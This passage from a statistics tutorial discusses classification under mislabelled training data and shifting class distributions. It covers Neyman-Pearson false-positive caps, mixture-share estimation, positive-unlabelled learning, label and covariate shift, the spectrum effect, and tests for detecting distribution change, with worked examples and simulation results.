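The cap can fail if the mislabelled cases are not typical of their class. Suppose the people who assign the labels can see the readings, and wrongly put half of the class 0 cases above 1.645 into class 1 but label everything else correctly. The cutoff that 5% of the remaining class 0 sample exceeds then falls to 1.45, and the true false-positive rate is 7.4%. The order-statistic method wouldn't remove this error.

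Correcting for more contamination than there is also breaks the cap. Let F be the share of the class 0 sample above the cutoff, and G the share of the class 1 sample above it. Solving the two mixture equations gives

true false-positive rate = F − (G − F) × u / (v − u).

At a cutoff of 1.95, with u = 0.05 and v = 1, this formula converts the observed false-positive rate of 5% into the true rate of 2.5%. But if someone believes that u is 0.10 when it is 0.05, the formula gives a cutoff of about 1.37, where the true false-positive rate is 8.6%.

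### What needs no correction

A threshold of 1 on the true ratio is also a threshold of 1 on the observed ratio, whatever u and v are. This threshold minimises the balanced error, the average of the two error rates, so anyone with that aim can treat the labels as correct. Menon and colleagues show that the balanced error in the mixed samples is

(v − u) × true balanced error + (1 − (v − u)) / 2,

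and that it is essentially the only measure of its kind that can be optimised without knowing the amount of mixing.

The AUC follows the same formula. If 15% of each sample has the wrong label, the running example's AUC appears to be 79% instead of 92%, but the better of two classifiers still has the higher apparent AUC. More mixing makes learning harder, and the bounds that Menon and colleagues prove on the loss from imperfect estimates grow in proportion to 1/(v − u).

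For most other aims, including a cap on the false-positive rate, we need to know u and v.

### Why the data can't reveal the mixing shares by themselves

Suppose the class 1 sample is pure and the class 0 sample has the density 0.9 p0 + 0.1 p1. Two explanations fit:

- Class 0 has the density p0, and 10% of its sample is mislabelled.
- Class 0 has the density 0.9 p0 + 0.1 p1, and every label is right.

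Both explanations predict the same data, so collecting more cases can't show which is true. The choice matters because, with the running example's p0 and p1, a cutoff of 1.645 has a false-positive rate of 5% under the first and 10.9% under the second.

The usual remedy is to assume irreducibility. The distribution p0 is irreducible with respect to p1 if it contains no share of p1, meaning that we can't write p0 as γ p1 + (1 − γ) r for any positive γ and any distribution r. Blanchard, Lee and Scott used this condition in 2010 to estimate the share of one distribution in another. Blanchard and colleagues later applied it in both directions to mislabelled classes. They proved that if neither class contains a share of the other, and u is less than v, the observed distributions determine u, v, p0 and p1. The solution is the one with the most mislabelling that the data allow.

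In the example, irreducibility rules out the second explanation, but that explanation could be true. For instance, one healthy person in ten might have a harmless condition that gives the same readings as the disease. Someone who assumed irreducibility would then blame those readings on bad labels, choose the cutoff of 1.645, and get a false positive rate more than double a 5% cap. Data with the same kind of mixed labels can't reveal the mistake, but checking the true class of some of the suspicious cases could.

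For continuous distributions, the condition holds in both directions exactly when the likelihood ratio gets arbitrarily close to zero and also grows without limit. The running example meets the condition, because its ratio, e^(2x − 2), does both. Two normal distributions with different variances never meet it in both directions. In the earlier example, where the means are equal and the variances are 1 and 4, the ratio never falls below ½, so half of class 1 could be a copy of class 0. Moving the means apart shrinks this share quickly, to 26% when they are 2 apart and 3.5% when they are 4 apart.

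### Estimating the shares

Under irreducibility, the extremes of the observed ratio reveal the mixing. Its lowest value, m, is (1 − v)/(1 − u), and its highest, M, is v/u. Solving for the shares gives

u = (1 − m) / (M − m) and v = M × u.

Extreme ratios are difficult to estimate because they occur where there are few observations. In the running example, with 5% contamination and a pure class 1 sample, about 0.92% of the supposed class 0 cases have readings above 3, compared with 15.9% of class 1. Even if all of the 0.92% were mislabelled, the contamination couldn't be more than 0.92/15.9, or 5.8%. Readings above 2 give a looser limit of 9.3%, and readings above 4 give a tighter one of 5.1%. But in a sample of 1,000 supposed class 0 cases, only about nine have readings above 3 and about one has a reading above 4.

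Menon and colleagues instead train a classifier on the mixed labels and estimate the shares from the lowest and highest probabilities it gives. The classifier has to be flexible, because a plain logistic regression can give probabilities close to 0 and 1 however bad the labels are, which would suggest no mislabelling. A single odd case can set the minimum or maximum, so they suggest the 1st and 99th percentiles as a safer alternative.

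They tested the method by flipping 20% of the positive training labels and 40% of the negative ones. On a collection of spam and ordinary emails, the error rate on correctly labelled test cases was 6.5% after training on clean labels, 10.8% after training on flipped labels with estimated flip rates, and 10.3% with the true flip rates. On handwritten digits, the corresponding error rates were 3.6%, 4.06% and 4.05%. Estimating the flip rates therefore added little to the error, and most of the increase came from training on flipped labels.

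### Positive and unlabelled data

Sometimes one sample is clean and the other has no labels at all. A hospital may have records of confirmed patients and a random sample of the public, for example, but nobody whom doctors have confirmed to be healthy. Researchers call this positive-unlabelled learning. The public contains a share π of class 1, so v = 1 and u = π, and Bayes' theorem gives

posterior = π × f1 / f0.

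Treating the unlabelled people as healthy therefore ranks everyone correctly, but converting the ranking into probabilities requires the prior π. Under irreducibility, the maximum of f1/f0 is 1/π, so π can also be estimated from the data. By contrast, estimating a new population's prior from a classifier's outputs requires labelled cases from both classes.

In a different version, the hospital has one sample of the public and has identified only some of the patients in it. Suppose it identifies each patient with the same probability c, regardless of the reading. The probability that someone has a positive label is then c times the posterior. If c is ½, this probability never exceeds 50%, so a classifier trained on these labels would never classify anyone as ill at the ordinary 50% cutoff. The right cutoff is 25%. Menon and colleagues trace the idea of estimating c from the highest predicted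 probabilities to Elkan and Noto (2008).

### Planning for the worst mixing shares

In *Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing Under Contaminated Likelihoods*, Wei and Varshney (2014) wanted a method that doesn't assume irreducibility. One of their problems was predicting which employees will resign within a year. The natural class 0 sample is current staff, which includes some people who are about to resign. Past resignation rates roughly indicate how many.

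One approach assumes that we know the two observed distributions exactly and can put limits on the mixing shares. The distributions rule out some combinations of shares, and the limits narrow the rest to a polygon. The approach then chooses the rule that minimises the highest expected cost over this polygon. For a given rule, the highest cost always occurs at a corner, so we only need to check the corners.

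For any rule better than guessing, the worst corners are those with little mislabelling. If mislabelling explains less of the overlap between the samples, the classes must overlap more. If one corner has the least mislabelling of both kinds, the method treats that corner as the true one.

In one example, the classes are normal with means 0 and 0.2 and standard deviations 1 and 2. Class 1 makes up 20% of the class 0 sample, and class 0 makes up 30% of the class 1 sample. The lowest expected cost is 0.337 with the true shares, 0.385 under the worst case in the polygon, and 0.419 if we assume the labels are perfect. Because the classes are equally common and the errors cost the same, the best threshold is 1 in all three calculations, so they all give the same rule, with a real cost of 0.337. The worst-case calculation predicts that cost more accurately than the one that assumes perfect labels,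 but it doesn't change any decisions. The method could change decisions when the priors or costs are unequal, but neither of the paper's examples tests that.

### Keeping the cap with noisy labels

Yao and colleagues adapted the order-statistic method to mixed samples. The user supplies the cap α, the tolerance δ, and values for u and v.

1. Split the class 0 sample into three parts and the class 1 sample into two. Train a score on one part of each.
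2. Use the scores in the second class 0 part as candidate cutoffs. For each, calculate an upper limit on the share of supposed class 0 cases above it, which fails with probability δ.
3. Use the remaining parts to estimate the correction (G − F) × u/(v − u), and subtract it from the upper limit.
4. Choose the lowest cutoff for which the result is at most α.

They simulated two normal classes with three measurements per case, and mislabelled 5% of each sample. The cap and the tolerance were both 10%.

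| Mislabelling assumed | Runs over the cap, 200 cases per label | Runs over the cap, 2,000 cases per label | False-negative rate, 2,000 cases per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original method) | 0.3% | 0% | 26.8% |
| 3% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 23.0% |
| 5% (correct) | 7.8% | 8.7% | 20.1% |
| 7% | 13.6% | 46.2% | 17.4% |

Overstating the mislabelling by two percentage points led to many violations, and more data made this worse by shrinking the safety margin. Yao and colleagues therefore ask experts for shares that are, if anything, too low. Unbiased estimates will often be too high, and in their simulations these failed to keep violations within the tolerance.

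Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, estimate the shares from the noisy data instead. Like Yao and colleagues, they assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. They replace irreducibility with the assumption that the log of the likelihood ratio is a linear function of chosen features of the observation. In the running example this log is 2x − 2, so the feature x is enough. For normal distributions with different variances, the features are x and x².

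This assumption can determine which of the two explanations for a contaminated sample is right. If ln(p1/p0) is a straight line in x, the log ratio of p1 to 0.9 p0 + 0.1 p1 is a curve, so only the first explanation fits the model. Zhang, Tian and Li prove that the shares and distributions then have a unique solution if the features aren't redundant and the label errors meet some further conditions. The distribution p0 can have any shape. Their method uses empirical likelihood, which gives each observed case its own probability weight.

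The calculation is a form of the EM algorithm. It starts with guesses for the class proportions, the error rates of the labels and the coefficients of the log ratio. It then repeats two steps until the likelihood stops rising:

1. For each case, calculate the probability of each true class, given the observation and the noisy label.
2. Use these probabilities to update the class proportions and label error rates, and as weights in a logistic regression that updates the coefficients.

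The procedure can stop at a solution that is only locally best, so Zhang, Tian and Li recommend running it from several starting points. They then choose the threshold at which the estimated false-positive rate meets the cap.

The table gives average results over 500 runs with a 5% cap, 10% mislabelling in each sample and 5,000 cases per label. The log ratio is linear for the normal classes but not for the heavier-tailed t-distributions.

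| Method | False positives, normal | False negatives, normal | False positives, heavier tails | False negatives, heavier tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the label errors | 0.6% | 62.2% | 0.9% | 65.6% |
| Yao and colleagues, true shares known | 3.8% | 32.6% | 3.8% | 37.8% |
| Zhang, Tian and Li | 5.0% | 27.9% | 6.1% | 28.2% |

With normal classes, the new method needs no outside knowledge of the shares and misses fewer class 1 cases. But the two methods have different aims. Yao and colleagues try to stay under the cap in 95% of samples, while the new method's average of 5.0% means that many samples exceed it. The theory of Zhang, Tian and Li guarantees only that the excess shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They say that combining their estimates with the order-statistic method would give the stronger guarantee. With the heavier tails, the average stays above the cap at every sample size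 because the model is wrong. It falls only from 6.3% with 1,000 cases per label to 6.1% with 5,000.

They also tested Yao and colleagues' method with bounds in place of the true shares, and found it as cautious as a method that ignores label errors. That comparison is unfair because the formula they print for the bounds always gives zero mislabelling, so the method had nothing to correct.

With more than two classes, ignoring label errors can push a class's error rate above its cap. In one simulation with three classes, Zhang, Tian and Li capped the error rate of one class at 10% and of another at 12%. About 7% of cases had a wrong label. The method that ignored the wrong labels had an error rate of about 16% on the second class, while the corrected method kept it at about 11%. The uncorrected method also misclassified over 99% of the third class, which had no cap, so apparently it couldn't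 meet both caps on the noisy labels even by giving up almost all accuracy on that class.

They found a smaller overshoot in satellite images of farmland, where the aim was to keep the error rate for one type of land under 10%. With about 17% of the training labels wrong, the method that ignored the wrong labels had an average error rate of 13.4% for that type, and the corrected method averaged 10.0%.

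## When the classes themselves change along with their proportions

Corrections for label shift assume that the distribution of cases within each class stays the same. If it changes too, a fixed rule's old cost line no longer applies, and estimates of the new prior can be badly wrong. In 2005 the journal *Machine Learning* published an exchange about when this assumption is reasonable.

### The 2005 exchange

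Researchers often measured a classifier's error rates once, plotted them on an ROC graph, and used them to predict its performance at other class proportions. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, argued that these predictions can be wrong when a class contains subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates, or when the class depends causally on the attributes (the measurements that describe each case).

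Their main example was a golfer who plays when the weather is pleasant and he has no other commitments. Suppose a classifier sees only the weather and predicts golf on every pleasant day. If half of all days are pleasant, and the golfer is free on half of the pleasant days and half of the others, he plays on 25% of days and the classifier's false-positive rate is one in three. If he then starts playing on 40% of days, the false-positive rate rises to two in three if the cause is better weather, but falls to one in six if the cause is fewer commitments. The new class proportions alone therefore aren't enough to predict the error rate, which also depends on why the proportions changed.

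Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, agreed about the golfer but argued that in many other problems the class causes the attributes. When an infection spreads, more people have fevers and coughs, but each infected person has much the same symptoms as before, unless the organism mutates. In a factory that coats fluorescent tubes, an ageing heating element fails more often, but an underheated coating still looks the same. In these cases the class proportions can change without affecting the error rates.

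Fawcett and Flach's last example was mobile phone fraud, where the numbers of fraudsters and honest customers vary for unrelated reasons. But honest customers include business users, teenagers and people who keep a phone only for emergencies, and fraudsters may differ from one another in similar ways. Fawcett and Flach conceded that if these groups grow at different rates, the error rates may change even though the class causes the behaviour.

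The two sides therefore agreed that error rates measured at one mix of classes are safe to use at another only if the class-conditional distributions stay the same. They disagreed about how much this restricts ROC analysis in practice. Fawcett and Flach thought it impossible to say which causal direction is more common in machine learning, and ended by asking how often the assumption of stable distributions fails, how much harm this does and what people should do instead.

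### Subclasses that grow at different rates

Suppose a test gives readings with variance 1 and a mean of 0 for healthy people, 1 for mild cases and 3 for severe cases. Class 1 starts as half mild and half severe, so its mean is 2, as in the running example. With a cutoff of 1.645, the test detects 26% of mild cases and 91% of severe ones, so its power is about 59%.

A population starts with 900 healthy people, 50 mild cases and 50 severe cases. If the number of mild cases grows to 450 and nothing else changes, nine in ten class 1 cases are mild and the power falls to about 32%. The cutoff is the same, and the test detects mild and severe cases at the same rates as before. The false-positive rate is still 5% because the healthy people haven't changed.

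The change also biases estimates of the new prior that are based on the share of positive results. Class 1 now makes up 36% of the 1,400 people, and 14.8% of all results are positive. Putting the old power of 59% into the formula gives an estimate of 18%. With this mix of mild and severe cases, the estimate is about half the true share whatever that share is, and more data won't correct it.

If the training labels distinguish mild from severe cases, we can treat them as separate classes. Label shift then holds exactly for the three classes, and the usual methods can estimate all three proportions. This doesn't help when nobody has recorded the subclasses, or knows that they exist.

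### The spectrum effect in medicine

Doctors have known about this problem since at least 1978 and call it the spectrum effect or spectrum bias. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain that many diseases are defined by a cutoff on a continuous scale, in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. For example, someone has diabetes if their true fasting glucose is at least 7.0 mmol/L. A test measures glucose with some error, so it mostly misclassifies people whose true value is close to 7.0.

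If glucose rises across a whole population, more people have diabetes, but healthy people also move closer to the cutoff, so a larger share of them test positive. More of the diabetics are also well above the cutoff, where the test rarely misses them. Power and the false-positive rate therefore both rise with prevalence. In simulations by Usher-Smith and colleagues, power and specificity each varied by about 30% as prevalence changed.

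A review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests found a statistically significant association between prevalence and power or specificity in about a third of them. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each point that prevalence rose. At that rate, a 20-point rise in prevalence would add 2 to 10 points to the false-positive rate, enough to exceed many caps on it. But the review compared different studies, so differences in how they chose their patients may explain part of the association.

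Usher-Smith and colleagues also describe an imaginary family doctor who is considering a test for bacterial infection, which about 10% of his patients with cold symptoms have. One study of the test compared infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and found a power and specificity of 97% each. Another study, in the general population, found a power of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If the doctor puts his own 10% into the formula for precision, he gets 78% with the first study's figures and 50% with the second's. Error rates from the wrong patients can therefore mislead even for infection, which was one of Fawcett and Flach's examples of a safe problem.

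### When the attributes change and the posterior doesn't

When attributes cause the class, the distribution of attributes can change while the posterior for each set of attributes stays the same, which is called covariate shift. Suppose a factory uses each machine's workload to predict whether it will break down within a year. The factory then takes on more work, so more machines have heavy workloads, but the risk of breakdown at each workload stays the same.

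| Use | Share of machines before | Share of machines after | True risk of breakdown | Risk after label-shift correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 60% | 20% | 10% | 21% |
| Moderate | 20% | 40% | 40% | 61% |
| Heavy | 20% | 40% | 80% | 90% |

The share of machines that break down rises from 30% to 50%. If both kinds of error count equally, the best rule before and after the change is to predict a breakdown only for machines in heavy use. After the change, this rule gets 26% of machines wrong. Applying the label-shift correction with the new share leads to predicting breakdowns for machines in moderate use too, which raises the error rate to 34%.

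The result can be worse if the factory has to estimate the new share from unlabelled machines. The true share is 50%, but the formula based on positive answers gives 72% and the EM procedure gives 96%. With a prior of 96%, the corrected rule predicts a breakdown for every machine and is wrong half the time. Averaging the uncorrected risks would have given 50%.

The uncorrected rule's error rates change, as Webb and Ting warned. Its false-positive rate rises from 5.7% to 16%, so a factory that had capped this rate at 6% would far exceed its limit. Under covariate shift, a Bayes cutoff on the posterior remains optimal but a Neyman-Pearson rule can exceed its false-positive cap, the reverse of what happens under label shift.

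Even when attributes cause the class, the posterior stays fixed only if the causes missing from the classifier's inputs stay the same. For the golfer, better weather leaves the probability of golf on a pleasant day at 50%, but fewer commitments raise it to 80%. A classifier that uses only the weather can't detect this change.

### Wrong distributions do more harm as samples grow

A wrong class-conditional distribution, unlike a fixed wrong prior, changes the rate at which errors become rarer as the number of observations per case grows. The table compares the two mistakes in the running example, with equal error costs. Each figure is the expected cost divided by the lowest attainable expected cost. In the last column, the classes are equally common and the rule uses a mean of 0 for class 0, whose true mean is 0.2.

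| Observations per case | Assumed prior 0.5, true prior 0.1 | Assumed class 0 mean 0, true mean 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.26 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 1.86 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 1.72 | 2.26 |
| 64 | 1.68 | 129 |

The wrong mean hardly matters with one observation. But each extra observation repeats the same small error in the likelihood ratio, and these errors add up, whereas the wrong prior enters the calculation only once.

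Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas (2021), in *Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing*, studied this for observations with finitely many possible values. Let E be the exponential rate at which one class's error falls when the assumed distributions are right. Let r be the largest divergence (a measure of difference, such as relative entropy) allowed between the assumed and true distributions of that class. For small r, the worst possible rate is about

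E − √(θr),

where θ depends on the assumed distributions and the threshold. Because of the square root, the rate falls very steeply near r = 0. Making the assumed distribution a hundred times closer to the truth, as measured by r, reduces the loss only tenfold.

In one of their examples, an event's assumed probability is 10% in class 0 and 80% in class 1, and the likelihood-ratio threshold is 1. If the probability in class 0 is really 12%, the false positive rate decays exponentially at a rate of 0.28 per observation instead of 0.35. After 50 observations, false positives are about 25 times as common as the assumed distributions imply.

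A larger mistake can reduce the error's exponential decay rate to zero. If the mean of class 0 in the running example is really 1.1, the average of many observations settles above the cutoff of 1, so with enough data the rule misclassifies almost every class 0 case.

Changing the threshold can sometimes fix the problem, but only if someone knows it needs to change. When the mean of class 0 is 0.2, the average observation still ranks cases correctly, and raising the cutoff from 1 to 1.1 restores the best rule for equally common classes. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas show that a suitable threshold restores the best trade-off between the two rates whenever each assumed distribution is a "tilted" version of the true ones, roughly a weighted geometric average of them. Avoiding assumptions about class 1 doesn't remove the problem. They found that the false-positive rate of Hoeffding's test,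 which uses only the distribution of class 0, is at least as sensitive to a mistake in that distribution.

### Checks that need no new labels

Lipton and colleagues' test for label shift assumes that the class-conditional distributions are unchanged, so it can't check whether they are. As *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) explains, a change in unlabelled data implies a change in class proportions only if those distributions are fixed.

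Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, devised a test that can sometimes show that the label shift assumption is false. Under label shift, the distribution of scores in the new data must be a mixture of the two old class distributions. The test finds the best-fitting mixture and measures the gap between it and the new distribution. It then simulates data from a fitted mixture to see how often chance alone would produce a gap as large.

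With enough machines, the test would reveal the factory's mistake. Before the change, 27% of the machines that broke down and 17% of those that didn't were in moderate use. Any mixture of the two groups would therefore have between 17% and 27% in moderate use, but in the new data the figure is 40%.

The growth in mild cases is harder to detect. The best-fitting mixture has about 22% in class 1, when the true share is 36%, yet its cumulative curve stays within about 3.7 percentage points of the real one. With a few hundred new patients, chance can produce a gap that large. Someone who looks only at the share of positive results can't detect the change, because a prior of 18% fits the observed 14.8% exactly.

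Some changes in the classes can't be detected from unlabelled data, however much there is. Vaz and colleagues tried their method on the running example's two bell curves, moving only the mean of class 0 in the new data. The method usually detected the change, except when the new mean was close to 2. Class 0 then looks just like class 1, so the data fit a population made up entirely of class 1.

The factory could face the same problem. Suppose its new shares of light, moderate and heavy use were 48.6%, 21.9% and 29.5%. These figures fit label shift exactly if half of all machines now break down, but they fit covariate shift equally well, with 37% breaking down. The best answer for machines in moderate use depends on which explanation is right, because their risk of breaking down is 61% under label shift and 40% under covariate shift.

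Failing the test doesn't always make the correction wrong. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) considers a weaker assumption, under which both class distributions may change as long as the likelihood ratio between them doesn't. If the new prior is known, the posterior correction is still exact, because it uses only the likelihood ratio.

### Checks with a few new labels

A few labels can resolve an ambiguity that unlabelled data leaves open. In the factory's ambiguous case, following about 60 machines in moderate use for a year would distinguish a risk of 40% from 61%, with about a 5% chance of error whichever is true.

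Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, offer a more general method called DetectShift. It trains a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and uses its output to estimate how far the distributions have moved. The total change in observations and labels, measured by relative entropy, splits in two ways:

total change = change in class proportions + change within classes

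total change = change in attributes + change in the posterior.

To test for a change within classes, the program shuffles the "old" and "new" tags among the cases of each class and recalculates the estimate many times. If the classes haven't changed, the estimate from the real tags should be similar to those from the shuffled tags. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that this test keeps its false-alarm rate under the chosen level. Their test for a change in the posterior replaces the new labels with random draws from an estimated posterior, so its false-alarm rate also depends on how accurate that posterior is.

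These guarantees limit false alarms but not missed changes. With ten labelled patients from class 1, the program could easily miss the fall in power from 59% to 32%, and it can't detect a new subclass that is absent from the labelled sample.

Labels often arrive one at a time, as patients get their diagnoses or machines break down. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) describes a way to check a correction proposed beforehand, perhaps by a regulator or from an earlier experiment, against the labels as they arrive. The check can confirm that the correction is consistent with the labels, but it doesn't estimate the size of the shift.
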